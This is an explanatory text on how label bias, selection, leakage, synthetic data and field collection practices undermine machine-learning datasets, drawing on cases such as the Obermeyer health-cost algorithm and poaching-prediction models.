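Suppose a group of similar patients each need $8,000 of care a year. If bills arrive early or late, individual labels may be off by $2,000 in either direction, but they still average $8,000, and the model will predict $8,000. Now suppose some of these patients live far from a clinic and get only three quarters of the care they need. Their labels average $6,000. A model that can distinguish these patients by their records will predict $6,000 for them, no matter how much data it is trained on. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026)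 makes the same point about statistical studies that use labels from a language model: the bias stays as the sample grows, while the reported margin of error shrinks.

Yes-or-no labels work slightly differently because a "yes" can be wrong in only one direction. A loan example in *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) combines random mistakes, which can affect anyone, with a bias against one group. If clerks made only random mistakes and flipped 5 percent of labels, applicants with an 80 percent chance of repaying would get a good label 77 percent of the time (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.05). Those with a 70 percent chance would get one 68 percent of the time, so the probabilities would be slightly off but the applicants would still be in the right order.

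Suppose that, before those random slips, the lender also mislabels a fifth of the good borrowers in one group as bad. For the 80 percent applicants in that group, the share of good labels falls to about 63 percent (0.64 × 0.95 + 0.36 × 0.05). They then rank below the 70 percent applicants from the other group.

Patterned error also undermines the common advice to give a model as much information as possible. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, show that an extra input can make predictions of the true outcome worse when the label is a proxy. For example, two people may have identical arrest records, though one lives in a heavily policed neighborhood and the other in a lightly policed one. The first is more likely to be arrested again, but the second probably had to commit more crimes to get the same record. Adding the neighborhood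 to the model therefore improves its predictions of arrest but can worsen its predictions of behavior. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues advise leaving out an input if, with the other inputs held fixed, it is related to the proxy in one direction and to the true outcome in the other.

### Health costs as a label for health needs

The best-known case of a bad proxy label comes from American hospitals. Many run programs that give patients with complex conditions extra nurses and appointments. Because these programs are expensive, hospitals use commercial software to choose which patients to enroll. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained the scores, inputs and label of one such algorithm for *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, access that outside researchers rarely get.

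The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year. The hospital automatically flagged patients above the 97th percentile for the program and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

The algorithm did well at predicting its label, which was cost. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anemia than White patients with the same score.

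The gap arose because Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including trouble getting to appointments, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. All the patients had insurance, so lack of coverage can't explain the difference. Leaving race out of the inputs didn't help, because the label reflected the same shortfall in care, and the previous year's claims probably did too.

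To measure the disparity, the researchers ran a simulation that replaced healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until Black and White patients at the cutoff were equally sick. The Black share of the flagged group rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The simulation used health outcomes that nobody could have known in advance, so a better label alone would not produce such a large change.

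A second experiment gives a more realistic idea of what a new label can do. The researchers trained three models in the same way on different labels and looked at the 3 percent of patients whom each ranked highest:

| Label | Black patients in the top group | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
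| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label from cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group, while that group's share of all costs fell by about a quarter. All three labels are defensible, and a developer who looked only at accuracy would have had little reason to worry about which one to use.

Doctors had the final say on enrollment but corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who joined the program, 19.2 percent were Black. Picking patients at random within each band of scores would have given 18.3 percent, while picking those predicted to have the most chronic conditions within each band would have given 26.9 percent.

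The hospital wanted to enroll the patients who would benefit most, and it used need as a stand-in for benefit. The study didn't test the assumption that the neediest patients benefit most. Some very sick patients may gain little from an extra nurse. To find out who benefits, researchers would have to compare similar patients with and without the program.

### What followed the 2019 study

When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients across the country. At the same score, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which reduced the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758. The result shows that a manufacturer can remove much of the bias by changing only the label. But the figure favors the new label,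 because the bias was measured by health and the new label included health. When the study came out, the manufacturer had not yet added the change to its product.

In Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, Obermeyer asked manufacturers to run "a basic set of audits" before their products reach patients. In 2020, Milliman, which sells risk models, tested two of its own diagnosis-based models for Medicare, the US public insurance program mainly for older people. It reported no sign of racial bias under the 2019 study's definition. The result is plausible, since diagnoses reflect illness more directly than bills do, but the company had an obvious interest in finding no bias.

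Later researchers have used the case to test new tools. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, published in 2025, compares the same three labels using only 1,024 patients, half of them Black and half White, and reports that its method can identify the least biased label from a sample of that size. If so, a team could compare labels before paying for a full dataset. However, the right answer was already known, so the method still needs to be tested on a case where the answer is unknown.

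According to *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models*, a 2026 review, the algorithm's high overall performance hid the bias until after deployment, and a fairness measure that does not depend on performance might have exposed it sooner. But the simplest such measure, the rate at which a model selects each group, would have made the algorithm seem to favor Black patients, who made up about 12 percent of the sample and 17.7 percent of those flagged. The researchers found the bias only when they compared the scores with a separate measure of health.

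### Copying old insurance decisions

Past human decisions are another common proxy, and their advantage is that companies have many of them. One practitioner whom Sambasivan and colleagues interviewed in 2020 worked on credit assessment in India and used insurers' past decisions on whether to accept claims. The practitioner estimated that 10 to 15 percent of these decisions were wrong and said that nobody could go back and correct the records.

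Among 1,000 old claims, that means 100 to 150 of the decisions that developers treat as the truth are wrong. A model that reproduces every decision scores 100 percent on those claims, even though it wrongly pays or refuses the same 100 to 150 people. A model that judges every claim correctly scores only 85 to 90 percent, so the worse model again gets the higher test score.

A model can repeat the assessors' mistakes on new claims only if the mistakes follow a pattern. If the assessors made mistakes at random, nothing in a claim's file would predict them, and a good model might be right more often than the assessors were. But if they routinely rejected valid claims from one small clinic, the model could learn to do the same.

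The estimate of 10 to 15 percent comes from one participant, who didn't explain how they reached it. The participant also said that two people may reasonably differ over whether to accept a claim, so some of these "errors" may be disagreements between assessors.

### Depression according to patients and doctors

*Whose Truth Is Ground Truth?* (Tonge and Adams, 2026) shows how much can depend on whose account becomes the label. The study used the records of 644,387 adults at American community health centers and similar clinics from 2012 to 2019. The patients had filled in the PHQ-9, a questionnaire about depression symptoms scored from 0 to 27, and the records showed whether a doctor or other provider had entered a diagnosis of depression.

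Scores and diagnoses often didn't match. Forty-three percent of patients scored 10 or more, the usual threshold for further evaluation, but only 19 percent had a diagnosis. Even among the 8,066 people who scored 26 or 27, which means reporting nearly every symptom nearly every day, only 44.5 percent had a diagnosis. Training a model on diagnoses would therefore have meant using nearly 4,500 extremely distressed people as examples of patients without depression.

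Tonge and Adams trained one decision tree (a model that sorts patients by yes-or-no questions) on the providers' diagnoses, one on the highest questionnaire scores, and one on cases where both agreed. All three had similar AUCs on held-out patients, between 0.62 and 0.63, but the most influential inputs differed. For the providers' label, the top five were an anxiety diagnosis, being White, being unmarried, smoking and being female. For the patients' label, younger age and blood pressure replaced race and sex in the top five. This fits earlier findings that American doctors underdiagnose mental health problems in Black patients.

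However, the trees differed in the severity of the depression they predicted as well as in whose assessment they relied on, because the providers' label covered 19 percent of patients and the extreme questionnaire scores only 1.3 percent. Some of the change in the inputs may come from severity. All three trees were also weak, missing at least two thirds of the cases they were meant to find. The disagreement between patients and providers is a firmer result because it doesn't depend on a model. A high questionnaire score isn't a diagnosis, but it is hard to believe that most people with 26 or 27 points were well.

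### Checking a label before training on it

The easiest precaution is to write down the construct before collecting or choosing any data. This requires the people who run a program to agree on what it is for. The care program was supposed to save the hospital money and help its sickest patients, and cost was a reasonable label for the first goal but a poor one for the second. A written definition can reveal such a conflict but can't settle it. It also helps little if a team writes it afterwards to suit the data it already has.

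A team can also check whether the label correlates with outcomes from outside the dataset. This requires a second measurement that does not share the label's faults, for at least some of the same people. *Proxy-Guided Measurement Calibration* (2026) proposes a way to correct biased records that also relies on outside measurements unaffected by the source of the bias. Guerdan and colleagues interviewed a data scientist who had proper reading scores from only a few schools. The data scientist's team checked pupils' performance on an early software lesson against those scores, then used the lesson performance instead.

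A strong overall correlation isn't enough to justify a label. Sicker people cost more on average, and *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a conventional validity check would have approved cost as a label. That is probably true of a check that stops at correlation. But Barocas and colleagues list six aspects of construct validity, taken from the psychologist Samuel Messick, that include whether a measure holds up across populations and what happens when people use it, and cost fails on both. The useful test is whether people in different groups with the same label have the same outcome on a separate measure.

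Comparing several candidate labels, as Obermeyer and colleagues did, requires several recorded outcomes for the same people and some extra training runs. The comparison shows how much the results depend on the choice of label, but not which label is right. It can also miss a fault that all the candidates share. A chronic condition enters the records only after a doctor diagnoses it, and *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) notes that poor care and barriers to access leave some groups underdiagnosed. A label that counts chronic conditions may therefore still understate the needs of people who rarely see a doctor.

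Domain experts can often spot such faults because they know how the records are made. *Moving beyond the empty cell* (El Mir, de Sousa and colleagues, 2026) describes an analysis of almost 25,000 intensive-care patients in the United States. Staff measured blood sugar 6 percent more often in Black patients and 11 percent more often in Hispanic patients than in White patients who were equally ill, and 8 percent more often in English speakers than in others. A nurse would know that the frequency of testing depends partly on how worried the staff are and whether they can talk to the patient, while a developer might take frequent testing as a sign of severe illness. El Mir and colleagues therefore want experts involved from the beginning.

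Such involvement takes time. One data scientist in the study by Guerdan and colleagues needed 20 to 30 rounds with a vet to define diseases in animal records. In each round, they read clinical notes, looked for animals the current definition had misclassified, and changed the rules. They stopped when the definition covered the main features of a disease, and accepted that about 10 percent would still be wrong. Experts are less help when their own habits cause the error. An assessor who has always refused a certain kind of claim will see nothing odd in the old refusals, and doctors who overlook depression can't point to the cases they overlooked.

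Sometimes no available label is suitable. Another participant was building a model to flag patients at risk of celiac disease in a general clinic, and it predicted test results accurately. But doctors had ordered the test only for people who already looked ill, so the data included no results for the clinic's other patients. The team considered several workarounds, found none that worked, and dropped the project.

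## Covering the cases the system will meet

Every test result in the abandoned celiac project may have been correct, but the problem was which patients the doctors had tested. Selection, the process that decides which cases enter a dataset, can ruin the dataset's fidelity even when every record is accurate.

Which cases enter a dataset depends partly on the team's choices, such as which hospital to partner with, and partly on events nobody chose, such as missed appointments or a broken sensor. One Indian healthcare practitioner asked Sambasivan and colleagues whether it made sense to take "90% of the data from one hospital" and expect a model to work everywhere. Participants in those 2020 interviews found getting representative data their biggest challenge after data collection itself.

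### Two hospitals and one average

Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 95 percent at hospital A and 70 percent at hospital B. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the model flags. The developers test the model on 1,000 diseased patients, 900 of them from hospital A, and report

0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 70 = 92.5 percent.

In use, each hospital has half of the diseased patients, so the sensitivity is

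0.5 × 95 + 0.5 × 70 = 82.5 percent.

The model misses 175 of every 1,000 patients instead of 75, even though it works just as well at each hospital as it did in the test.

If the developers know where the model will be used, they can correct the test result by reweighting. They divide each hospital's share of future patients by its share of the test set, and count each of its test patients that many times. A patient from hospital A gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.9, or about 0.56, and one from hospital B gets 0.5 / 0.1 = 5. The model found 855 patients at A and 70 at B, which count as 475 and 350 after reweighting. The correct result is therefore 825 out of 1,000.

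Reweighting makes the estimate less precise, because half of its weight now comes from only 100 patients. The 95 percent margin of error is about 4.5 percentage points, compared with 2.2 if the developers had tested 500 patients from each hospital. The uncorrected figure of 92.5 percent is wrong, but it has the smallest margin of the three, at 1.6 points.

If the test set has no patients from hospital B, the weight is 0.5 / 0, which is undefined, so reweighting can't correct the estimate. The developers then know only that overall sensitivity lies between 47.5 percent, if the model misses every case at B, and 97.5 percent, if it misses none. Reweighting also fails if the patients in the test set differ from others at the same hospital, for example because hospital B sent only its sharpest photographs.

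Developers can use the same weights in training, so that a mistake on a patient from B counts nine times as much as one on a patient from A. This may improve the model's performance at B, but the weights add no new patients, and the model may memorize the few from B.

### Attacks that nobody found

A dataset can include every area and still represent some much better than others. Rangers record poaching only when they find a snare, a cartridge or a dead animal, so on average

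recorded attacks = attacks × the chance of finding them.

*Exploiting Data and Human Knowledge for Predicting Wildlife Poaching* (2018) points out that animals are silent victims. Unlike victims of other crimes, they cannot call the police, and there are few other sources of reports.

Suppose poachers make 20 attacks in open grassland near a patrol post and 20 in dense forest. Rangers find 80 percent of the attacks in the grassland and 20 percent in the forest, so they record 16 and 4. A model trained on these records will rate the grassland four times as dangerous as the forest. If the park then moves patrols to the grassland, rangers will find even fewer of the attacks in the forest, and next year's records will appear to confirm the prediction.

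The Indian patrollers who disputed a model's predictions may have seen something similar. Their project's data lacked most attacks, but that alone need not make a ranking of areas wrong, since finding 20 percent of the attacks in every area would still leave the areas in the right order. The patrollers' objections suggest that the gaps were uneven, although Sambasivan and colleagues don't report where the missing attacks took place.

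Anyone who knows the finding rates can correct the counts by dividing each count by its rate; 16 / 0.8 and 4 / 0.2 both give 20. The forest estimate is very uncertain, though, because chance alone would often put the number of finds anywhere from 2 to 6, and the estimate anywhere from 10 to 30.

In practice nobody knows the finding rates, but rangers can estimate them from repeated visits. Suppose rangers visit many one-kilometer squares twice in a month. They find snares on both visits in 4 squares and on just one visit in 32. If p is the chance of finding snares on a single visit to a square that has them, the share of such squares with two finds is p², and the share with exactly one is 2p(1 − p). The ratio of the second share to the first is 2(1 − p) / p, which equals 32 / 4 = 8, so p is 0.2. The number of squares with snares is then 4 / 0.2² = 100, although rangers found snares in only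 36.

Ecologists call this an occupancy model. It assumes that a second visit is as likely to succeed as the first, but rangers remove the snares they find. If that makes a second find less likely, the method will underestimate p and overestimate the number of squares with snares.

Similar arithmetic shows why a record of "no poaching" can mean very different things. Say a square has a 30 percent chance of containing snares and rangers have a 20 percent chance of finding them on each visit. After one visit without a find, the chance that the square has snares is still

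(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 26 percent.

After ten such visits it is about 4 percent. Ordinary training would treat both squares as equally good examples of safe places.

Patrols also affect the poaching they record. *Game Theory on the Ground* (2020) found that increased patrolling in Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda deterred later poaching, and that confiscating snares had a stronger effect than walking farther. A low poaching count in a heavily patrolled area may therefore be correct. The evidence is also sparse, since only 2,063 of the study's 89,491 patrol observations between 2010 and 2016 were of poaching.

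### A corrected poaching model in the field

Xu, Gholami and colleagues (2019), in *Stay Ahead of Poachers*, built a model that takes patrol effort into account and tested it in two parks. They used records from Murchison Falls and Queen Elizabeth in Uganda and from Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary in Cambodia. They divided each park into one-kilometer squares and counted a square as positive if rangers had recorded poaching there in a three-month period. In Srepok, only 0.36 percent of the examples were positive.

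The method combined 10 to 20 models for each park. Each model learned from all the recorded poaching, but only from those "no poaching" labels where rangers had covered at least a set distance in the square, which differed from model to model. This raised the AUC by 0.100 on average compared with similar models that treated all labels alike. But the AUC here measures how well a model predicts what rangers will record, so it can't show whether the method finds hidden poaching.

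The field tests give better evidence. The researchers picked areas that rangers had seldom patrolled and sorted them by predicted risk, without telling the rangers which were which. The table gives their results for three of the four trials, with the last two columns calculated from their figures:

| Trial | Predicted risk | Squares patrolled | Squares with poaching | Kilometers per square | Squares with poaching per 100 km |
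|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murchison Falls, Nov–Dec 2017 | High | 18 | 6 | 4.0 | 8.4 |
| | Medium | 21 | 5 | 1.5 | 15.7 |
| | Low | 10 | 2 | 1.3 | 15.9 |
| Murchison Falls, Jan–Mar 2018 | High | 36 | 17 | 5.5 | 8.6 |
| | Medium | 34 | 7 | 2.5 | 8.4 |
| | Low | 13 | 1 | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| Srepok, Dec 2018–Jan 2019 | High | 42 | 14 | 2.5 | 13.5 |
| | Medium | 40 | 5 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| | Low | 36 | 0 | 2.3 | 0 |

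In every trial, rangers found poaching in a larger share of the high-risk squares than of the low-risk ones. Xu and colleagues judge the model by this share because the model makes a prediction for each square. But in the first trial, rangers walked about three times as far in each high-risk square, and rangers who walk farther find more snares, which is the problem the model was built to handle. They found less poaching per kilometer in the high-risk squares. That measure is also imperfect, because a square counts only once however long rangers search it, so the first trial is weak evidence of how well the model works.

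The first Srepok trial is much more convincing because rangers covered nearly the same distance per square in the high-, medium- and low-risk groups. In the second trial, rangers found poaching in 7 of 22 high-risk squares, 2 of 25 medium-risk squares and no low-risk squares.

Some of the paper's other figures are weaker evidence. Srepok's rangers removed over a thousand snares in the first month, compared with their usual two or three hundred. But the park had more than twice as many rangers as in 2016, and the researchers criticize an earlier trial for also using historical averages as its comparison. They report that allowing for the model's uncertainty increases snare detection by 30 percent, but they calculated this by scoring patrol plans with the model's own predictions, not by counting snares in the field.

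A newer model estimates the chance of poaching and the chance of detecting it separately. Kong, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested it on records from the two Ugandan parks in *Generative AI Against Poaching*. They scored it by AUPR, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high when a model raises few false alarms and misses few cases. For Murchison Falls, the model averaged 0.411 over five test years. Without the part that estimates the chance of detection, it scored lower in every year and averaged 0.297.

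This is good evidence that modeling detection helps predict what rangers will find. But the true level of poaching is unknown, so Kong and colleagues also had to score their model against recorded finds. They built each month's test areas around the 20 squares with the most recorded poaching, which leaves out places where rangers find little. They plan field trials in Uganda and Nigeria that will keep patrol effort similar across risk groups and count snares per kilometer, which would avoid the main weakness of the first Murchison Falls trial.

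### Crashes that destroy their own records

Sometimes the most important events are missing from the data because they prevent recording. A product owner who analyzes data from fleets of cars told Gopinath and colleagues that the worst crashes destroy the car's recording hardware. A team can study 10,000 crashes, think it understands them, and then discover that it lacks "the 10% most important crashes, which is 95% of the fatal accidents".

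If the 10,000 recorded crashes are 90 percent of the total, about 1,111 are missing. Suppose there were 100 fatal crashes altogether, with 5 in the dataset and 95 among the missing. About 1 in 2,000 recorded crashes would then be fatal, compared with roughly 1 in 12 of the missing ones. A safety team using only the recorded crashes would greatly underestimate the danger. Driving more cars for longer would add crashes to the dataset, but most of the fatal ones would still be missing.

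Counting each of the 5 recorded fatal crashes 20 times would correct the number of deaths but add no information about how the 95 unrecorded ones happened. The recorders survived those 5 crashes, perhaps because the impacts were milder or came from a different direction, and the other 95 may have had different causes.

The percentages are one practitioner's estimate for one company's equipment and don't apply to every recorder. US rules require event data recorders, which store crash data, to keep working during and after front and side crash tests, according to NHTSA, the country's road-safety agency. These tests don't cover fires or much faster collisions. A company can fill part of the gap with other evidence, such as police reports, inspections of wrecks, or data the car transmits before impact. These sources provide less detail than a recorder, but they don't depend on the recorder surviving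 the crash.

### Known and unknown dangers

The automotive standard ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers dangers that arise when nothing in the car has broken. It applies to systems that rely on complex sensors and algorithms to understand their surroundings. In an example from ISO, an emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. Whatever leads to the mistake is called a triggering condition.

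The standard divides driving scenarios into four areas, depending on whether they are hazardous and whether engineers know about them. Engineers work to make the known hazardous scenarios safer and to find the unknown ones. Finding them is hard because a team can't find a hazard in a dataset that excludes it, as the fleet data excludes some crashes.

*Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) stresses that the areas represent the number of scenarios, not the amount of risk. Risk also depends on how often a scenario occurs and how severe the harm is. A dataset might therefore contain 90 percent of all scenarios and still miss most of the risk, just as the fleet data contained 90 percent of crashes but few of the deaths.

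*SCOUT* (2025) defines scenario coverage as the degree to which a dataset includes all possible conditions, behaviors and hazards in the setting the system was designed for. Nobody has a complete list of these, so nobody can calculate coverage directly. The review *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) notes that ISO 21448 suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk but gives no way to measure the size of the set of hazardous scenarios.

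Engineers can instead drive a car on real roads and count dangerous events, including ones they hadn't thought of. If such events occur independently at a steady average rate of one every B kilometers, the chance of seeing none in d kilometers is e^(−d/B). To show with 95 percent confidence that events are no more frequent than that, the car must drive about 3B kilometers without one. If B is 1 million kilometers, the car must drive about 3 million. For fatal crashes, B is perhaps 200 million kilometers, so the car must drive about 600 million.

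The calculation also assumes that the test drives are a fair sample of the roads, weather and traffic that customers will meet. Three million kilometers of test drives in sunny Arizona are weak evidence of how the system will perform in snow in Sweden.

Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, assessed ways to reduce this testing. They conclude that the usual calculation requires an impractical amount of driving for highly automated cars, but that every alternative has substantial shortcomings and none can fully replace road tests. Their conclusion is more believable because the work was funded by a car-parts company that would benefit from less testing.

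Simulation can find some unknown hazards earlier. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes software that generates layouts with features such as clutter and narrow passages. If a layout causes the navigation system to cross a safety limit, the software flags it as a previously unknown hazard. Engineers can then add it to the known hazards and work on a fix. The method can find only hazards that its simulated world can represent.

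### Data from another region

When a team reuses data from elsewhere, the new place may differ in its mix of cases or in what the same case looks like. If hospital B has more elderly patients than hospital A, but the model works equally well for elderly patients at both, the developers can reweight A's results by age. If B's camera makes the same disease look different, reweighting A's photographs cannot reveal the problem, and the team needs labeled photographs from B.

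A developer often can't tell which situation applies. One researcher in India told Sambasivan and colleagues that medical models transfer very poorly between American and Indian hospitals, and blamed missing background information more than poor data. Without records of the equipment and procedures, the team couldn't tell whether a difference in the signals came from the patients or the machines. The American clean-energy team whose satellite model failed, by contrast, knew how its target area differed.

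Poaching data from one park also transfer badly to another, even within a country. Murchison Falls and Queen Elizabeth are both Ugandan savanna parks, 500 kilometers apart. Xu and colleagues explain that Murchison Falls is round, with a protected core, so most poaching happens near its edges. Queen Elizabeth is long and narrow, and people can easily reach its center. A model trained on data from Murchison Falls could learn that areas far from the boundary are safe from poachers, which would be a dangerous assumption in Queen Elizabeth. Kong and colleagues found the parks too different to simply pool their records.

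In Belize, the change was even larger for the same family of poaching models. SMART, which makes patrol-recording software, reports that earlier trials had shown the model could predict snares. The Belize reserve has no snaring, and its rangers instead face illegal logging and hunters with guns. Even complete records of snares contain little information about where armed hunters will go.

### When the test set overlaps the training set

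Even with the right cases, a team can get a misleading test score if it splits them badly into training and test sets. Leakage occurs when training gives a model information about the test cases that it would not have in real use. A common cause is having data about the same person in both sets, as with the left and right eyes mentioned earlier.

Suppose a dataset contains ten photographs of each of 500 patients, and a program randomly puts 80 percent of the photographs in the training set and 20 percent in the test set. A test photograph shows a patient who is not in the training set only if that patient's other nine photographs also landed in the test set, which has a probability of about 0.2⁹, or one in two million. Nearly every patient in the test set is therefore also in the training set.

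If photographs of the same patient are in both the training and test sets, the model may learn to link that patient's blood vessels with the diagnosis without learning much about the disease itself. Suppose it is right about 95 percent of new photographs of patients in the training set but only 80 percent of photographs of other patients. The test score will be about 95 percent, even though nearly everyone in a screening program will be new to the model. The remedy is to assign all of each patient's photographs to one set or the other before doing anything else. A team that already has a score can retrain and retest with this split, and a large drop in the score indicates leakage.

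Time causes a similar problem. If February and April are in the training set and March is in the test set, the model only has to fill in a gap between months it knows. A park planning next season's patrols has only past records, so Xu and colleagues trained on three years and tested on the fourth. In Srepok, their best method had an AUC of 0.847 for 2017 but only 0.680 for 2018, so a team that tested on just one of those years could have reached quite different conclusions depending on the year. Xu and colleagues didn't use all the older records, which go back up to 18 years, because changes in ranger numbers, prices and logging had made them less useful.

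Copies cause leakage too. Developers often enlarge a dataset by adding rotated or brightened copies of its images. If they do this before splitting the data, an original may end up in the training set and its copy in the test set. Preventing leakage doesn't improve coverage, however. A test set from hospital A contains no patients from hospital B, even if it is perfectly separated from the training data.

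### Collecting and testing group by group

Stratified collection means setting a target for each group in advance, such as 500 diseased patients from each hospital. It prevents a convenient source from dominating the dataset and gives rare groups enough cases for a useful estimate. A team that collects more of a rare group than its natural share can reweight the results afterwards.

Choosing the groups is difficult. Five hospitals, four age bands, three camera types and two sexes make 120 combinations. To include 100 diseased patients in each, a team needs 12,000 such patients, and if 2 percent of people have the disease, it must screen about 600,000 people. Teams therefore have to decide which differences matter, and a few of the practitioners in the 2020 interviews asked domain experts to do this. In one West African country, for example, they consulted experts about how cancers varied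 between populations.

Reporting results by subgroup is the easiest remedy, since it usually needs no new data. In the first example, it would have shown that the 92.5 percent figure combined 95 percent and 70 percent. But estimates for small groups are imprecise. With 100 diseased patients from hospital B, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points. If a group has ten diseased patients and the model finds seven, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 35 to 93 percent. Teams should therefore publish the number of cases beside each result. Subgroup reporting also can't cover groups that nobody recorded, and it doesn't correct the problems it reveals.

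Testing at a site that contributed no training data can reveal differences that nobody thought to record. A team with data from five hospitals can approximate this by training on four and testing on the fifth, repeating until each hospital has been the test site. The worst of the five results is often more useful than the average.

Testing at a single outside hospital, even on many patients, doesn't show how much a model's performance varies between hospitals. If its sensitivity typically varies by 10 percentage points from hospital to hospital, a test on 10,000 patients at one of them gives a precise figure for that hospital, but sensitivity at the next could easily be 10 or 20 points lower. The team would learn more about how the model will perform elsewhere by testing it on 200 patients at each of ten hospitals. For high-stakes uses, outside testing seems the most valuable of these remedies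 because the team doesn't have to guess the important differences in advance.

A test at a new site can only support what the team carries over to it, whether that is the method or a trained model. For their trial in Srepok, Xu and colleagues trained a new model on Cambodian records. The trial therefore supports the method in a different kind of park, but it doesn't show that a model already trained on Ugandan records would work there.

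### Synthetic cases

Some teams try to fill gaps with synthetic data. One practitioner's complaint to Gopinath and colleagues, that artificial examples cluster around the few real ones they come from, follows directly from how simple generators work. A common method takes two real cases, a and b, and creates a new one between them:

new case = a + t × (b − a), where t is a random number from 0 to 1.

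If the real tumors in a dataset measure 2, 3 and 4 millimeters, every synthetic tumor made by interpolating between them will measure between 2 and 4. Even a million of them would not include a 10-millimeter tumor. Neural networks that generate images can produce tumors outside this range, but training pushes them toward the examples they have, and three small tumors contain little information about what a large one looks like.

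New information has to come from outside the dataset, such as from a physician's description of large tumors or the physics of how fog scatters light. The product owner whose data lacked crashes used artificial scenarios for rare events. A few practitioners in the 2020 interviews deliberately degraded clean images so that their models would handle bad ones better. These methods can cover cases that the dataset lacks, provided the knowledge behind them is right. Another automotive participant in the 2026 interviews doubted whether computer-rendered scenes captured real conditions.

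Two measures help judge synthetic data. Resemblance, often called precision, is the share of synthetic cases that lie close to a real one. Diversity, often called recall, is the share of real cases that have a synthetic one nearby. Suppose a team holds back 100 real tumors from training, 80 small and 20 large, and its generator produces only realistic small ones that cover the whole range of small tumors. Resemblance is 100 percent and diversity is 80 percent. The team must compare against held-back cases because a generator that copies its training examples would score perfectly against those examples.

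A single combined score can hide the difference. One popular measure, the Fréchet distance, compares the averages and the spreads of the two datasets. For one bell-shaped measurement, its square is

(difference in averages)² + (difference in spreads)².

Suppose real tumors average 6 millimeters, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 2. One synthetic set has the correct average but a standard deviation of 0.5, and another has the correct standard deviation but an average of 7.5. Both score 2.25, although the first set varies too little and the second set's tumors are too large.

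All these measures compare synthetic data with the real data a team already has. If the fleet dataset lacks fatal crashes, a generator could score perfectly on resemblance and diversity without producing a fatal crash. A more useful check is to train one model with the synthetic cases and one without, then test both on real cases from where the model will be used. So a team that hopes synthetic patients will improve its model at hospital B still needs data from real patients there to test it.

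## The people who collect the data

Patients appear in a dataset only if somebody records them. Nurses, patrollers and survey workers decide how carefully to measure, which houses to visit and what to write when they can't do a test.

### From a village check-up to a training file

In Rajasthan, India, government nurse-midwives examine pregnant women and infants at village health camps. Each nurse-midwife serves about 200 women and infants across four or five villages and also runs other health programs. For *Measuring Data Collection Diligence for Community Healthcare*, Karunasena, Ambiya and colleagues (2020) worked with a charity there to detect careless record-keeping.

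Many of the camps have no private bathroom, so the nurse doesn't ask for a urine sample. Yet the state's database contains a high share of normal urine results. Blood pressures show signs of rounding, with fewer high readings than one would expect in pregnancy. The database records fewer than half of the expected deaths of mothers and children.

Suppose a nurse sees 200 pregnant women, 20 of whom have high blood pressure. She measures 60 of the women and writes 120/80 for the other 140. If she skips women regardless of their health, she will record about 6 of the 20 cases. The invented readings are unfaithful, and they are also unreliable because a second nurse who measured the same women would get different numbers. But if the first nurse writes 120/80 again next month, her records will look consistent.

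The record can change again after the camp. Somebody types the paper forms into a web portal, and developers may later delete rows with empty fields. If one nurse leaves the urine field blank because she did no test, and a colleague who also did no test writes "normal", deleting the incomplete rows removes the honest nurse's patients and keeps the invented results.

### Accounts from clinics and patrols

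Developers described similar problems to Sambasivan and colleagues in 2020. One Indian healthcare project needed recordings of at least ten minutes, but 25 to 30 percent were shorter because doctors didn't want to run the test that long. Including the short recordings would make the data less reliable, since brief samples of a changing signal can vary from one recording to the next. Discarding them could reduce fidelity. If doctors cut recordings short on busy days or with restless patients, the remaining data would come mostly from quiet days and calm patients.

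In an American wildlife project, people in the field often forgot to reset a location app, which then saved their position every hour instead of every five minutes. At a walking speed of 3 kilometers an hour, that puts the points 3 kilometers apart instead of 250 meters, so they can miss most of the one-kilometer squares on a route. A poaching model using such data would treat ground that rangers had searched as unsearched. The data would also be less reliable, because the same walk would produce a different set of squares if it began half an hour later.

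Pay also affects the data. According to the founder of an Indian health startup, one community health worker said they had once collected good data but lost interest as their pay stayed at 3,000 rupees a month, about $40 at the time. A worker in this position may skip measurements, which makes the records less repeatable, or skip distant houses, which makes them less representative.

In a few cases, field workers made up data, either because the extra work was unpaid or because they were paid per task. Inventing a record saves effort, and when workers are paid per task, it also earns them money. A repeat visit would not reproduce the invented record.

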